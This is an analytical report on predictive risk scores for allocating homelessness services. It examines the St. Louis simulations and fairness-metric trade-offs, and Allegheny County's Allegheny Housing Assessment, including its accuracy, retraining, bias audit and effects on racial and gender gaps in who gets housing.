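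In 2023, the households that gained were generally poorer than those that lost, with an average income of $872 a month against $2,009, and had called the hotline more often. Of households already homeless when they entered the system, 80% gained and 10% lost, compared with 5% and 36% of those at imminent risk of losing a home. Among households headed by men, 43% gained and 20% lost, compared with 31% and 22% of those headed by women. Households that lost had more children, an average of 1.4 against 0.5 for those that gained.

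Some of these losses are worse than the figures suggest. To make room for others, the program moved some households from prevention to shelter, and their risk of return rose by only 3 points on average. But the measure starts counting after a household leaves its first service, so it doesn't count the home a family might lose when it gets a shelter bed instead of help with the rent.

### Simple rules instead of individual predictions

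An agency could also use the predictions to write a few group-based rules that staff and clients could check. Kube, Das and Fowler tested such rules in *Community- and Data-Driven Homelessness Prevention and Service Delivery*, with advice from community partners in St. Louis. Households that still had a home got prevention. Homeless people with at least two of three conditions (an alcohol problem, a drug problem or a disability) had priority for transitional housing. Families with children and fewer than two of these conditions had priority for rapid rehousing, and everyone else entered a lottery.

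In a simulation with the same budget, these rules lowered the predicted return rate from 27.82% to 26.78%. Choosing a service for each household individually lowered it to 26.17%, so the simple rules achieved more than half of that reduction. Lowering the rate further, to 25.61%, took 25% more money.

No method particularly favoured Black households. Households headed by women fared worse than those headed by men under every method, but the simple rules made the gap much smaller than it actually was.

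These figures are also likely to be optimistic. The researchers first included mental illness among the problems that gave priority for transitional housing, but dropped it after the estimates suggested that people with mental health problems did relatively badly there. They then used the same estimates to judge the revised rules. A fair test would need data from new households. On average, transitional housing was only 2 points better than rapid rehousing, with an uncertainty range from 12 points better to 7 points worse.

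### When fairness measures disagree

People who accept all these estimates can still disagree about which group an allocation favours. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, used the St. Louis predictions for 3,375 households that needed a bed. They compared the service each household got with the services predicted to be best and worst for it. Improvement is how much better the household did than it would have under its worst service, and regret is how much worse it did than it would have under its best.

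A household's improvement and regret add up to the gap between its outcomes under the best and worst services for it. That gap averaged 7 points for households without children and 4 points for those with children. If an agency gave both groups an average improvement of 2 points, households without children would be 5 points short of their best outcome and families would be 2 points short. To leave both groups 2 points short, it would have to give households without children an average improvement of 5 points and families 2. No allocation can equalise both measures unless the average gap is the same in both groups.

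The caseworkers' actual decisions show the same conflict. Households without children had 1.3 points more improvement, while families had 1.6 points less regret, so each group came out ahead on one measure. Black men had 2 points more improvement than white men but also 0.9 points more regret. The choice of service mattered more for Black men than for white men. Transitional housing was the best option for 95% of Black men and 80% of white men, and for 46% of Black women and 34% of white women.

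Regret compares people with an ideal that no city could afford for everyone, so it is useful for arguing that the budget is too small, while improvement is more useful for judging how an agency spent the money it had. Using ratios instead of differences can also change the answer. If one household's chance of staying housed rises from 20% to 30% and another's from 60% to 70%, both gain 10 points, but the first chance grows by half and the second by a sixth.

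A rule that maximises total benefit isn't neutral between groups either. Mashiat and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average results from each service but more variation between individuals in one. The rule gave 65% of the more varied group their best service, compared with 46% of the other, because people with extreme results have the most to gain from the right service.

### What people do when they see predictions

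In practice, a caseworker would probably see the predictions and then decide. In *Just Resource Allocation?*, Kube, Das and colleagues (2022) studied how predictions affect such choices, using 458 participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

Participants first guessed how likely various households were to return to homelessness, and half of them saw examples with the model's answers. They then chose one household from each of ten pairs for a place in transitional housing. Half saw only a description of each household, and the other half also saw whether the model rated its risk low, medium or high under each service. Finally, everyone chose from pairs using only the predictions.

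For this last task, 179 people had no instructions about whom to favour. In their choices, 94 mostly favoured the household with the better expected outcome in transitional housing, 67 mostly favoured the one with the worse prospects in shelter, and 18 had no clear preference. Among those with a clear preference, people who had already seen predictions were much more likely to favour outcomes. Of these, 82 favoured outcomes and 44 favoured vulnerability, compared with 12 and 23 among those who had seen none. Seeing predictions about who would return seems to have led some people to judge by that standard, although nobody had told them to.

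Predictions also widened the difference between people who favoured outcomes and people who favoured vulnerability. The researchers scored choices in the second task from 0 to 10, where 10 meant always choosing the better outcome. With descriptions alone, both groups scored a little over 4. With predictions, those who favoured outcomes scored 6.8 and those who favoured vulnerability scored 2.7. Some of this difference may arise because the researchers grouped people by their answers in the last task. Someone who had settled on a way of using the predictions could have carried it over to that task.

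A household with a 15% chance of returning after shelter and a 10% chance after transitional housing is likely to do well in either, so transitional housing helps it only slightly. Because the study used only three levels of risk, its results don't cleanly separate participants who wanted the best outcome from those who wanted the biggest improvement. The participants were also members of the public, overwhelmingly white and male, and caseworkers may respond differently.

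The format of a score affects how often staff face this conflict. The experiment used pairs of households chosen so that the vulnerability rule and the outcome rule disagreed. In random pairs of real St. Louis households, the two rules disagreed only 1.5% of the time when risks were given as low, medium or high. With exact probabilities, they disagreed 33.5% of the time, and 63.1% of the time when five households competed for one place.

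## Allegheny County: building a risk score from public records

Allegheny County has used a risk score to help decide who gets housing since 2020, whereas the St. Louis predictions never reached caseworkers. The Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) scores people from 1 to 10 using records the county already holds, such as jail bookings, shelter stays and claims to Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes). It replaced the VI-SPDAT as the county's main tool for ranking people for permanent supportive housing, rapid rehousing and bridge housing (the local name for transitional housing).

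### From the tender to the 2025 update

In 2014 the county's Department of Human Services invited proposals for using predictive analytics in its services. It received 15 and chose researchers from two universities in New Zealand and two in California, according to the department's *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). Members of the team built a score for screening reports of child maltreatment, which the county launched in 2016. In 2017, researchers at Auckland University of Technology began working on housing.

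The methodology paper, *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2020), lists the county's complaints about the VI-SPDAT. An assessment could take up to 45 minutes. Staff had to ask people in crisis about drug use and sex for money, often with no housing to offer afterwards. Many people whose records showed time in jail told interviewers they had never been there. The county also already had much of the information in its data warehouse, a database that links records from many public services.

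The AHA went live on 28 August 2020. That November, the researchers updated it with more data because the pandemic had weakened its predictions. The next update came in August 2025, when the county's own analysts retrained the model. *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, January 2026) describes the changes.

The county's supply of beds in bridge housing, rapid rehousing and supportive housing fell from 2,961 in January 2020 to 1,847 in January 2025.

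### Which records and which outcomes

For each person, the software collects facts from the warehouse about jail, courts, child welfare, assisted housing, homeless services and health care. The 2020 version had more than 370 facts per person, such as the number of months spent in jail in the past year. For people in families it had 1,106, because it also used the records of partners and children.

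The researchers wanted to find the people whom homelessness would harm most. They considered predicting deaths, but only about 1.5% of the adults in their data had died within a year, which was too few to train a model on. They also wondered how to explain such a prediction to a client. Instead, they chose three events as signs of harm: a Medicaid-funded stay in a mental health ward, a booking at the county jail, and four or more emergency-room visits, each within 12 months of the assessment.

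They tried a fourth event, use of substance abuse services, and dropped it. People with the highest predicted use were not clearly more likely to die than others, and getting treatment may be a good sign.

Each event has its own model. In the 2020 version, a method called LASSO kept only the facts that improved the predictions, which left 77 for mental health, 34 for jail and 25 for emergency rooms. In the 2025 version, LASSO still selects the facts, but a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, makes the prediction. The county also added a fourth model, which predicts any shelter stay or contact with street outreach in the 12 months after the assessment.

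The county's documents conflict on whether the models use race. The FAQs say they don't, and the 2020 paper says the first version didn't. But the January 2026 report lists race and ethnicity among 30 candidate demographic variables, and the homelessness model includes 29 of them. If that list is right, the model almost certainly uses race, ethnicity or both. The county should publicly clarify this, since federal civil rights law forbids discrimination in allocating this housing.

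### Working out one score

A single model that predicted any of the events would mostly find people at risk of the most common one, so the researchers turned each model's predictions into points. Each model sorts people into 20 equal bands by risk. Band 20 earns 5 points, bands 18 and 19 earn 4, bands 15 to 17 earn 3, bands 10 to 14 earn 2, and bands 5 to 9 earn 1. The software adds up each person's points and divides people into ten equal groups by their totals, with the top group scoring 10.

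Since 2025, points from the homelessness model have counted triple, so band 20 earns 15 and bands 5 to 9 earn 3. Homelessness can now account for 15 of the 30 possible points, as many as the other three events combined.

In an invented example, a woman has had several psychiatric admissions and often goes to the emergency room, but she usually stays with relatives. A man has spent most of the past two years in shelters and rarely sees a doctor.

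| Model | Her band | Her points | His band | His points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in a mental health ward | 20 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Four or more emergency-room visits | 18 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Jail booking | 7 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| **Total before the update** | | **10 of 15** | | **3 of 15** |
| Homelessness | 8 | 3 | 20 | 15 |
| **Total after the update** | | **13 of 30** | | **18 of 30** |

She would have ranked far above him before the update, but he now ranks above her, although neither person's records have changed. Whether 18 points is enough for a score of 10 depends on how many other people have more points.

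Small differences in score matter most near the top, because single adults who score 10 and families who score 7 or more are the most likely to get supportive housing or rapid rehousing. Among people with the same score, those who are chronically homeless go first, and veteran status also breaks ties. Intake staff can ask for a case conference if a score doesn't fit what the client has told them. Clients can't opt out of the AHA.

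### How accurate it is

The county has published AUCs for all three tools.

| Outcome within 12 months | VI-SPDAT | AHA before the update | AHA after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in a mental health ward | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Four or more emergency-room visits | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Jail booking | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Shelter stay or street outreach | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The VI-SPDAT's first three figures match those the researchers calculated in 2020 from older assessments, so the columns are not strictly comparable. In that 2020 test, the first AHA did much better than in this table, with 0.83 for mental health stays and 0.79 for emergency-room visits. It may have declined because people used hospitals differently after the pandemic. Using the score may also have contributed to the decline, if housing prevented some of the events the model had predicted.

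Among people who score 10 on the updated AHA, 58% later stay in a shelter or have contact with street outreach, compared with 32% of everyone assessed. They make up 16% of the people with that outcome, about half the share that a perfectly accurate score could identify in a group of the same size.

The county also tested both versions on people assessed between March and May 2025. Within two weeks, 19.0% of those who scored 10 on the new version had a shelter stay or outreach contact, compared with 15.2% of those who scored 10 on the old one and 8.3% of everyone assessed. This is the more convincing test because these assessments came after all those in the new model's training data. But it followed people for only a short time, and it could not cover the two health outcomes because Medicaid claims take months to arrive.

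Adding the four models together makes the score worse at predicting each outcome. The jail model alone has an AUC of 0.83 for jail bookings, compared with 0.72 for the combined score. The mental health model alone has an AUC of 0.79 for mental health stays, compared with 0.71 for the combined score. The homelessness model is only slightly better than chance at predicting mental health stays and emergency-room visits, with an AUC of 0.55 for each. So the people most likely to stay homeless are mostly not the people most likely to be in hospital. The weight on each model determines which of them get housed, and accuracy figures alone can't show what that weight should be.

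### Five years of barely predicting homelessness

From 2020 to 2025, the county ranked people for housing with the earlier AHA, which predicted who would still be homeless only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.54).

This was partly deliberate, because the researchers had built three models of future homelessness and rejected them all. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.72, and the people with the highest predicted risk were no more likely to die than anyone else. The Centre for Social Data Analytics concluded that people recorded as homeless for a long time are probably not those at highest risk of actual homelessness. The records show only contact with services, so they leave out anyone who sleeps in a car and avoids outreach workers.

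On this view the AHA measured vulnerability, so its low AUC for homelessness was not a fault. But this defence has limits, because housing may not prevent much for someone who is likely to be in and out of hospital next year with or without a home. The researchers estimated that all the chosen events were less common among people who got supportive housing, but those people may have differed from the others in ways that were not recorded.

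The earlier score also ranked chronically homeless people lower than the VI-SPDAT did. In simulations of 415 places for single adults and young people, chronically homeless people received 56 fewer places under the AHA than under the VI-SPDAT, even though both simulations applied the county's priority rules for chronic homelessness.

The county added the homelessness model because it believes that rapid rehousing and supportive housing "effectively eliminate" future homelessness. If they do, the people at highest risk also benefit most, so ranking by risk is the same as ranking by benefit. The claim is doubtful for rapid rehousing. In the data from Petry and colleagues, nearly half of the people who scored 8 on the VI-SPDAT and entered rapid rehousing returned to the homelessness system within a year. The higher AUC therefore shows that the county is better at finding people who will stay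 homeless without help, but not that the help it offers will work for them.

The new outcome may also reflect people's current homelessness more than their future homelessness, because people must already be homeless to be assessed. In the training data, 9.3% had a shelter stay or outreach contact within two weeks and 31.6% within a year, so nearly three in ten of those who met the definition did so in the first two weeks. Many of these early contacts probably belong to the spell of homelessness that led to the assessment. One of the models the researchers rejected in 2020 had excluded the first two months for this reason.

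### Retraining a score that is already in use

The updated model was trained on 18,008 assessments from January 2016 to June 2024, nearly twice as many as the 9,213 used for the November 2020 version. But after August 2020, the AHA influenced who got housing. If housing prevents bad outcomes, the people with the highest scores would have fewer of them, and a model trained on their records would underestimate their risk without housing.

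For example, suppose 100 people have high scores and half of them would go to jail without housing. The county houses 50 of them, and 5 of these go to jail. Of the 50 who are not housed, 25 go to jail. A model trained on all 100 would put the risk at 30%, when the risk without housing is 50%. The next version of the score would then rank similar people too low.

The county first trained the model only on people who did not get supportive housing or rapid rehousing. In the example, this gives the right answer of 50% (25 of 50), but it removes half the high scorers from the data. If the county assessed another 900 people with low scores and housed 45 of them, the high scorers would fall from 10% of the data to under 6%, and the model would be trained mainly on people whose ranking matters least.

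The second step, inverse propensity score weighting, corrects for this. The county estimates each person's chance of getting housing and gives more weight to people who had a high chance but did not get it. In the usual form of the method, the weight is 1 divided by the chance of not getting housing. Each remaining high scorer had a 50% chance of not getting it, so each counts as 2 people, and the 50 represent the original 100. Each remaining low scorer had a 95% chance of not getting it and counts as about 1.05 people, so the 855 represent 900.

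To estimate the chance that an assessment would lead to housing, the county trained another model on 27,709 assessments, 13% of which had done so. The model used the year, the person's scores, chronic homelessness, priority-group membership and the caseworker's identity. Its AUC was 0.88.

### Where the weighting can fail

The method assumes that, among people with the same estimated chance of housing, luck more or less decided who got it. But some people miss out because they are in jail or hospital when a place comes free. Suppose this was true of 10 of the 50 high scorers in the example. They are more likely than the others to have a booking on their record, and the weighting counts each of them twice, so the model would overestimate the jail risk of similar people. Others miss out because a relative has taken them in, which would lower the estimate. A caseworker might know either reason,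 but neither is among the facts the county used to estimate the chances of housing.

The method also needs enough people who were likely to get housing but didn't. Overall there seem to be plenty, because even in the tenth of assessments with the highest estimated chance of housing, 44% did not lead to it. But in a small group that nearly always gets housing, the few unusual people who didn't would have to represent everyone else in the group.

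The county left people who got supportive housing or rapid rehousing out of the training data, but it kept people who went into bridge housing. Living in bridge housing doesn't count as a shelter stay or outreach contact, so someone who spends the year there could look like a person who left homelessness without help.

The first version had avoided most of these difficulties because the VI-SPDAT, which was used to allocate housing at the time, had little connection with the outcomes. The researchers trained one model on everyone and another without the people who had been housed, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores. This suggests that the average scores were similar, but the models could still have ranked individuals differently.

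### What the records miss

The county can observe mental health stays and emergency-room visits only for people on Medicaid, so it trained the models that predict them on 13,673 of the 18,008 assessments. It found that the Medicaid group had much the same mix of race, gender and disability as the full set. The models also draw a person's medical history from Medicaid and county-funded care, so someone whose treatment was paid for privately can look healthier than they are.

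This gap may grow. *'All hands on deck'* (Ocneanu, November 2026) reported a projection that nearly 26,000 county residents would lose their health insurance in 2027 because of changes to Medicaid. Anyone who loses coverage and then becomes homeless will have a gap in their claims, which the models could count as good health.

As with the VI-SPDAT, service use is an imperfect sign of harm, even when the records are complete. For example, the researchers noted that people without transport may go to the emergency room less often than others who are just as ill. They checked their choice of events against deaths, which are recorded whether or not someone sought care. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, people with scores in the top tenth were about twice as likely to die within a year as the rest. This supports the score as a measure of harm on average, but it doesn't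 show which seriously ill people had low scores because they avoided hospitals.

Domestic violence is missing altogether. Staff ask about it separately, and some housing is only for people fleeing it.

### The interview for people with thin records

People who have just moved to the county may have no records there. If the county created a person's identification number less than 90 days before the assessment, staff use the Alt-AHA, a short interview that also gives a score from 1 to 10. The county estimates that this happens in about 5% of cases. If any adult in a family has a number that new, staff do both assessments and use the higher score.

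The 90-day rule depends on the age of the record, not how much is in it. A man who used one county service six years ago and then moved away would pass, and the AHA would count his empty file as a sign of low risk. He also would not benefit from the higher of two scores, as a family might.

The researchers built the Alt-AHA from 5,059 old VI-SPDAT interviews. They first removed 39 questions that staff disliked asking or found repetitive, then kept the answers that best predicted the same three harms. The current version for adults without children has 27 questions. They are worded more gently than those in the VI-SPDAT but still cover trauma, jail, debts and behavior that others might consider risky. The Alt-AHA therefore still depends on what people choose to tell an interviewer.

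The county reports AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78 for the three harms, higher than the updated AHA's 0.66 to 0.72. The first range is probably too high because the researchers calculated it in 2020 on all 5,059 interviews, including the ones they had used for training.

A bigger problem is that in 2025 the county added a homelessness model to the AHA but not to the Alt-AHA, whose AUC for homelessness is 0.55. People scored with either tool compete for the same housing. If the man in the worked example had the same history but came from another county, he would be assessed on his risk of going to hospital or jail and would probably score low. As a local resident, he gets half his possible points for homelessness.

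### The audit before launch

The county commissioned the research firm Eticas to check the model for bias before launch. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness*, finished in March 2020, Castillo, Martín Zamorano and colleagues (2020) analysed 5,550 records. They counted single adults who scored 9 or 10 as high risk. For each event, they then worked out how many of the single adults who went on to have it had scored below 9.

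| Share missed among single adults | Women | Men | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in a mental health ward | 54% | 41% | 43% | 49% |
| Frequent emergency-room visits | 57% | 41% | 46% | 51% |
| Jail booking | 62% | 61% | 62% | 59% |

The score missed more than half of the single women who later had a mental health stay. Among families, it missed a larger share of Black people than of white people who later went to jail (68% against 51%) or often visited the emergency room (64% against 55%).

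The auditors found no serious discrimination, but they rated the risk of bias against women as medium. They treated a gap as a problem only if one group's rate was at least 50% higher than the other's, and the two largest gaps between single women and men were 32% and 39%. With a 25% threshold, both would have counted as problems.

The auditors also asked whether a score built on hospital and jail events would measure the risk of homelessness, and rated this concern as low. Their evidence was that error rates for the three events differed little between groups, but this doesn't show whether the events are a good measure of homelessness risk. The later AUC of 0.54 shows that the concern was justified. The auditors did recommend rebuilding the model every year, monitoring its results for women, and explaining it clearly to clients.

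In *DHS's Response to Eticas' Report* (2020), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services largely agreed with Eticas. It accepted that single women would remain at a slight disadvantage even after the county applied its priority rules, and promised that the researchers would track error rates by gender and report regularly. It also planned to rebuild the model after a year and to invite bids in 2021 for an outside evaluation. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Homelessness Predictive Risk Model for Allegheny County, US* mentions the same plan.

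The rebuild took almost five years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* lists the 2020 audit but no later outside evaluation, although the county has shared score data with independent researchers.

### Fewer women at the top

The update moved places from women to men. Women made up 30% of the single adults who scored 10 on the old version and 23% on the new one. Their share of heads of families who scored 7 or more fell from 83% to 71%. The racial mix hardly changed. In a different comparison on the county's web page, women fall from 34% to 24% of people scoring 10.

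The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains that 38% of men and 26% of women have a shelter stay or outreach contact within a year, so a score that includes homelessness favours men. It still concludes that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources". That is a fair conclusion about race but not about gender. If the county gave 100 places for single adults to people who scored 10, women would get 23 of them instead of 30, nearly a quarter fewer. Families headed by men would get 29 places in 100 instead of 17.

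It is also the second such shift. In the 2020 simulation, single women got 137 of 415 places (33%) under the VI-SPDAT and 123 (30%) under the first AHA. If about 59% of single adults assessed are still men, as they were then, the audit data imply that a single man used to be about 1.6 times as likely as a single woman to score 10 and is now about 2.4 times as likely.

Whether this is unfair depends partly on the purpose of the county's housing. If the aim is to house people who would otherwise be in shelters or on the street, and more of them are men, more places should go to men. Keeping the old shares of men and women would mean passing over some men at higher recorded risk.

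But the score's accuracy depends on the records behind it. A woman who sleeps on an acquaintance's sofa, or goes back to a violent partner because she has nowhere else, has no shelter stay or outreach contact, so the data show her as having left homelessness. If women do this more often than men, the new model underestimates their risk and the update has made an existing disadvantage worse. The county could test part of this by comparing how often the new score misses women and men who go on to have each outcome, as the auditors did in 2020. The January 2026 report gives the gender mix of the high scorers but not those error rates. The test would still miss women whose homelessness was never recorded. Finding them would take a survey that follows people after their assessment, whether or not they use services again.

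## Allegheny County: what the score changed in who was served

The county's accuracy figures measure how well the AHA predicts harm, but not who got housing because of it. Cheng and colleagues studied this using housing assessments from January 2018 to March 2022, checking which ones led to enrolment in supportive housing, rapid rehousing or transitional housing. Because the AHA launched in August 2020, they ran it on the older records to find the score each client would have had.

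The analysis included only single adults who were Black or white. Families and young people made up 36% of assessments, and the county's rules for ranking them are more complicated. That left 6,542 assessments, 4,323 from before the launch and 2,219 from after it.

### Decisions followed the score

Before the launch, staff ranked people by the VI-SPDAT. Clients' scores on the VI-SPDAT and the AHA were only weakly correlated (0.22). Clients with high VI-SPDAT scores were more likely to get a place, but clients with high AHA scores were not.

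Cheng and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of enrolment changed with each extra point on the AHA score, holding constant race, age, gender, chronic homelessness, disability, veteran status, domestic violence, the year and the season. The score's log-odds coefficient was -0.01 before the launch and 0.30 after it. An extra point therefore made almost no difference to the odds before the launch, and raised them by about 35% afterwards (e^0.30 = 1.35).

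Suppose a client who scores 5 has a 10% chance of enrolment, or odds of 1 to 9. Five more points multiply the odds by about 4.5, to roughly 1 to 2, so a similar client who scores 10 has about a 33% chance. Before the launch, both would have had about a 10% chance.

The chance of getting a place probably rises more slowly at low risk scores and faster near the top. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (Lee, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a large US county that sorts people into queues by risk score and serves each queue in order of arrival. People below the top three queues have "effectively no chance" of a place. The paper doesn't name the county, but one author works for Allegheny's Department of Human Services and the description fits.

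The score doesn't fully determine who gets housing. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services built a model to predict which assessments lead to housing, using scores, priority groups and the caseworker's identity. The 10% of assessments with the highest predicted chance of housing accounted for only 42% of placements.

### The racial gap remained

| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
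| Average VI-SPDAT score before launch (1 to 16) | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Average AHA score before launch, calculated later | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Average AHA score after launch | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Service rate before launch | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Service rate after launch | 19.5% | 23.3% |

The VI-SPDAT seems to explain why white clients were more likely than Black clients to get a place before the launch. White clients scored higher on it, and Black and white clients with the same score were equally likely to get a place. Replacing it with a more even score should have narrowed the gap, but the gap was 3.1 percentage points before the launch and 3.8 points after it. If providers had enrolled Black clients at the white rate after the launch, about 43 more of Black clients' 1,141 assessments would have led to a place.

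Service rates rose for both groups, but a score can't increase the number of places. Judging by the figures, assessments fell from about 135 a month to 117, while enrolments rose from about 22 a month to 25.

Cheng and colleagues report no evidence that the gap narrowed, but this doesn't show that it stayed the same. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the gap could have narrowed by about 3 points, which would have closed it, or widened by about 5.

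### Black clients with high scores

The overall rates may hide an improvement for the people at highest risk. Among clients who would have scored 9 or 10 on the AHA, providers enrolled white clients more often than Black clients before the launch, but this difference seemed to disappear afterwards. One of the regressions compares the odds of enrolment for Black clients with those for similar white clients, where 1 means equal odds.

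| AHA score | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| 5 to 8 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 9 or 10 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

A tool that corrected the VI-SPDAT's low scores for Black clients would produce a pattern like this in the top group, but the numbers are too small to be sure the pattern is real. The estimated improvement for Black clients in the top group, relative to the bottom group, is a factor of 2.5, with an uncertainty range of about 0.7 to 9.8. Cheng and colleagues therefore don't claim that the launch changed the gap at any level of risk.

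The table's post-launch column excludes everyone who had the Alt-AHA interview, but the pre-launch column includes people with equally thin records. Some of the change between the columns could come from this difference.

### Who got the interview

After the launch, staff used the Alt-AHA for 24.5% of white clients and 11.8% of Black clients. The combined rate was 18%, while the Allegheny County Department of Human Services estimates that about 5% of cases lack enough data for the AHA.

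Part of the difference is due to the rules. The county's FAQs mention only the 90-day test of a person's record. During the study, staff also had to use the interview if someone had moved to the county within the past 90 days, had not lived there consistently, or was fleeing domestic violence and might have been unable to use services. Under these rules, staff would interview a former resident who came back with an old, nearly empty file if they learned he had been away. But records failed the 90-day test more often than the county's estimate suggests, for about 9% of Black clients and 18% of white clients.

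The software still produces an AHA score for people who have the interview, and the higher of the two scores counts, so the interview can move someone up the list but never down. This makes sense for people whose sparse records make them look safer than they are, but it also gives everyone interviewed a second chance at a high score. Among clients who had both scores, the two were unrelated, with a correlation of -0.02. If each were equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, a client would have a 10% chance of getting a 10 with one score and a 19% chance with two. The real advantage is probably smaller, because many of the people interviewed had low AHA scores.

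White clients gained more from this rule. The interview set the priority of 20.7% of white clients and 8.0% of Black clients. In this group, providers enrolled 30.0% of white clients and 15.4% of Black clients. These percentages imply about 67 of 223 white clients and 14 of 91 Black clients, so 13 more enrolments would have given Black clients the same rate. (The paper also says that the interview score counted for 370 clients in all, which doesn't match the 314 implied here.)

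The published rates make it possible to divide up the 3.8-point gap:

- About 1.1 points arise because the interview set the priority of a larger share of white clients.
- About 1.2 points arise because, among clients whose priority came from the interview, providers enrolled white clients more often.
- The other 1.5 points arise among clients whom the county ranked by the AHA. Providers enrolled about 21.5% of white clients and 20% of Black clients in this group, a difference that could easily be chance.

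So the interview accounts for roughly 60% of the gap, which supports Cheng and colleagues' view that it was the main source.

The interview favoured white clients, whose Alt-AHA scores averaged 6.1 compared with 5.1 for Black clients, but this gap is harder to explain. The Alt-AHA uses questions from the VI-SPDAT, so it may have kept some of its racial gap. White clients without long records in the county may also have been in more danger. To find out, researchers would have to compare what later happened to Black and white clients who had the same interview score and didn't get housing. With only 399 interviews, the study was too small for that.

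### Eligibility rules

Cheng and colleagues also attribute part of the gap to rules on who can enter a programme and who has priority. After the launch, white clients were more likely than Black clients to meet two important criteria, chronic homelessness (38.6% versus 35.4%) and disability (93.9% versus 91.0%). Black clients were more likely to be veterans (7.8% versus 6.4%), which worked in their favour.

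These differences are too small to explain most of the gap. Even if providers had enrolled every chronically homeless client and nobody else, the gap would have been only 3.2 points. If chronic homelessness raised a client's chance of a place by 30 points, which would be a large effect, the difference between the groups' rates would account for about 1 point of the gap. If nobody without a disability had got a place, 24.8% of white clients with a disability and 21.4% of Black clients with one would have been served, still a gap of 3.4 points.

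The regressions suggest much the same. Among clients without an interview, before and after the launch, Black clients had 17% lower odds of enrolment than white clients with the same AHA score. Adjusting for eligibility, age, gender and time reduced the difference to 15%. This small reduction may understate the role of eligibility, because adding strong predictors to a logistic regression tends to make the other effects look larger.

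For clients who had the interview, the same kind of adjustment reduced the difference in odds from 55% to 48%. The adjusted difference was no longer statistically significant, mainly because the estimate had become less certain, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They call the evidence of a racial gap in this group borderline.

### How much room staff had

Intake workers could not move a client up the list just because they thought the client deserved it, but they and their colleagues made other decisions that affected who got a place.

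Staff used their judgement most clearly in deciding whether to use the Alt-AHA. They had to use it in the situations listed above and sometimes used it in others, but always had to record a reason. For both Black and white clients, the main reasons included not living consistently in the county and poor data. Another main reason was low use of services for white clients, and having no identification number in the county's system for Black clients. The rules did not require an interview for low use of services, so workers seem to have used their own judgement there, perhaps because they knew that the AHA treats an empty file as a sign of low risk. This is sensible, but it raises the priority only of clients whose workers think of it, and not of others with similar files.

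Staff could also ask for a case conference about a client whose score seemed wrong. According to the county's FAQs, the score is used only to rank people, and a homeless resource coordinator makes the final decision on referrals. Cheng and colleagues did not count how often staff departed from the ranking, whether through case conferences or coordinators' decisions. They could see the recorded reasons for an interview, but not every judgement staff made afterwards.

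Housing providers also kept some influence. Before coordinated entry they chose their own clients, and many resisted losing that power, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *A Bumpy but Worthwhile Ride* (2021). A manager at a programme for domestic violence victims said the county had always been open to redoing an assessment when she disagreed with the result. She gave the example of people who make their situation sound better than it is and turn out to be eligible when asked again. A client without an advocate like her may never be reassessed.

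Staff could also affect the outcome by keeping the waiting list up to date. The 2021 report describes a check-in every 30 days, instead of every 45 as in the study. People who missed it became inactive until they made contact again. The list fell from almost 1,000 households in early 2017 to about 300 by late 2020. The county saw this as a success, because very few inactive people called back to say they still needed help. But people who miss a check-in because they have no phone may fail to call back for the same reason, so their silence doesn't show that they have found a home.

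When a client reached the top of the list, the coordinator tried to contact them and confirm that they still qualified. If phone calls failed, the county often asked its Field Unit, a seven-person street team, to look for the client. The county says it checked whether the waiting-list rules affected any group more than others, but its report contains no figures by race. Any racial difference in who drops out at this stage would add to the gap in enrolment, even if the scores were equal across races.

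### How far to trust the comparison

The pandemic is the biggest problem for comparing the years before and after August 2020. Pennsylvania's stay-at-home order took effect in Allegheny County in March 2020 and ended there in September, a few weeks after the AHA launched. The county quickly changed its programmes to reduce the number of people without a home, and service rates rose for both racial groups during the order. The gap between them narrowed briefly after the launch and widened again about a year after the order began, although the differences in these quarterly figures were not statistically significant. Controlling for year and season can't fully separate the AHA's effect from the other changes in those months.

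An earlier change makes comparisons with the "before" period harder to interpret. Before November 2018, the county used the VI-SPDAT to sort people into separate lists for rapid rehousing and supportive housing. Some people with high scores waited for scarce supportive housing while others with lower scores got rapid rehousing. Among families with a score of 8, 48% got a place, a higher rate than among those with scores from 9 to 12. That month, the county opened rapid rehousing to people with higher scores as well, and the rate for families with a score of 8 fell to 17%. According to the 2021 report, the effect on individuals was similar.

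White clients had higher VI-SPDAT scores, so the new rule may have favoured them. If it did, the racial gap just before the AHA launched was wider than the average for 2018 to 2020, and the AHA narrowed it more than the study suggests. Cheng and colleagues could check this by splitting the earlier period at November 2018.

The study's outcome measure is also broad. It counts enrolment, which is not the same as moving into a home, and it treats supportive housing, rapid rehousing and transitional housing as the same. If one group got more supportive housing and the other got more rapid rehousing, their service rates could match even though the first group got help that lasted much longer. The study counted assessments instead of people. Someone with three assessments and one enrolment counts as one success in three, so a group whose members ask for reassessment more often will have a lower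 rate even if just as many of them enrol.

The research team had close ties to the county. Rhema Vaithianathan led the development of the AHA, Alexandra Chouldechova had given feedback on its methods, and Cameron Drayton had worked part-time at the county as an intern. The county read the paper before publication and suggested changes, including one to the regression on whether decisions followed the score, but it could not block publication. The team disclosed all of this. Its main result is awkward for the tool's supporters, which makes it less likely that these ties influenced it.

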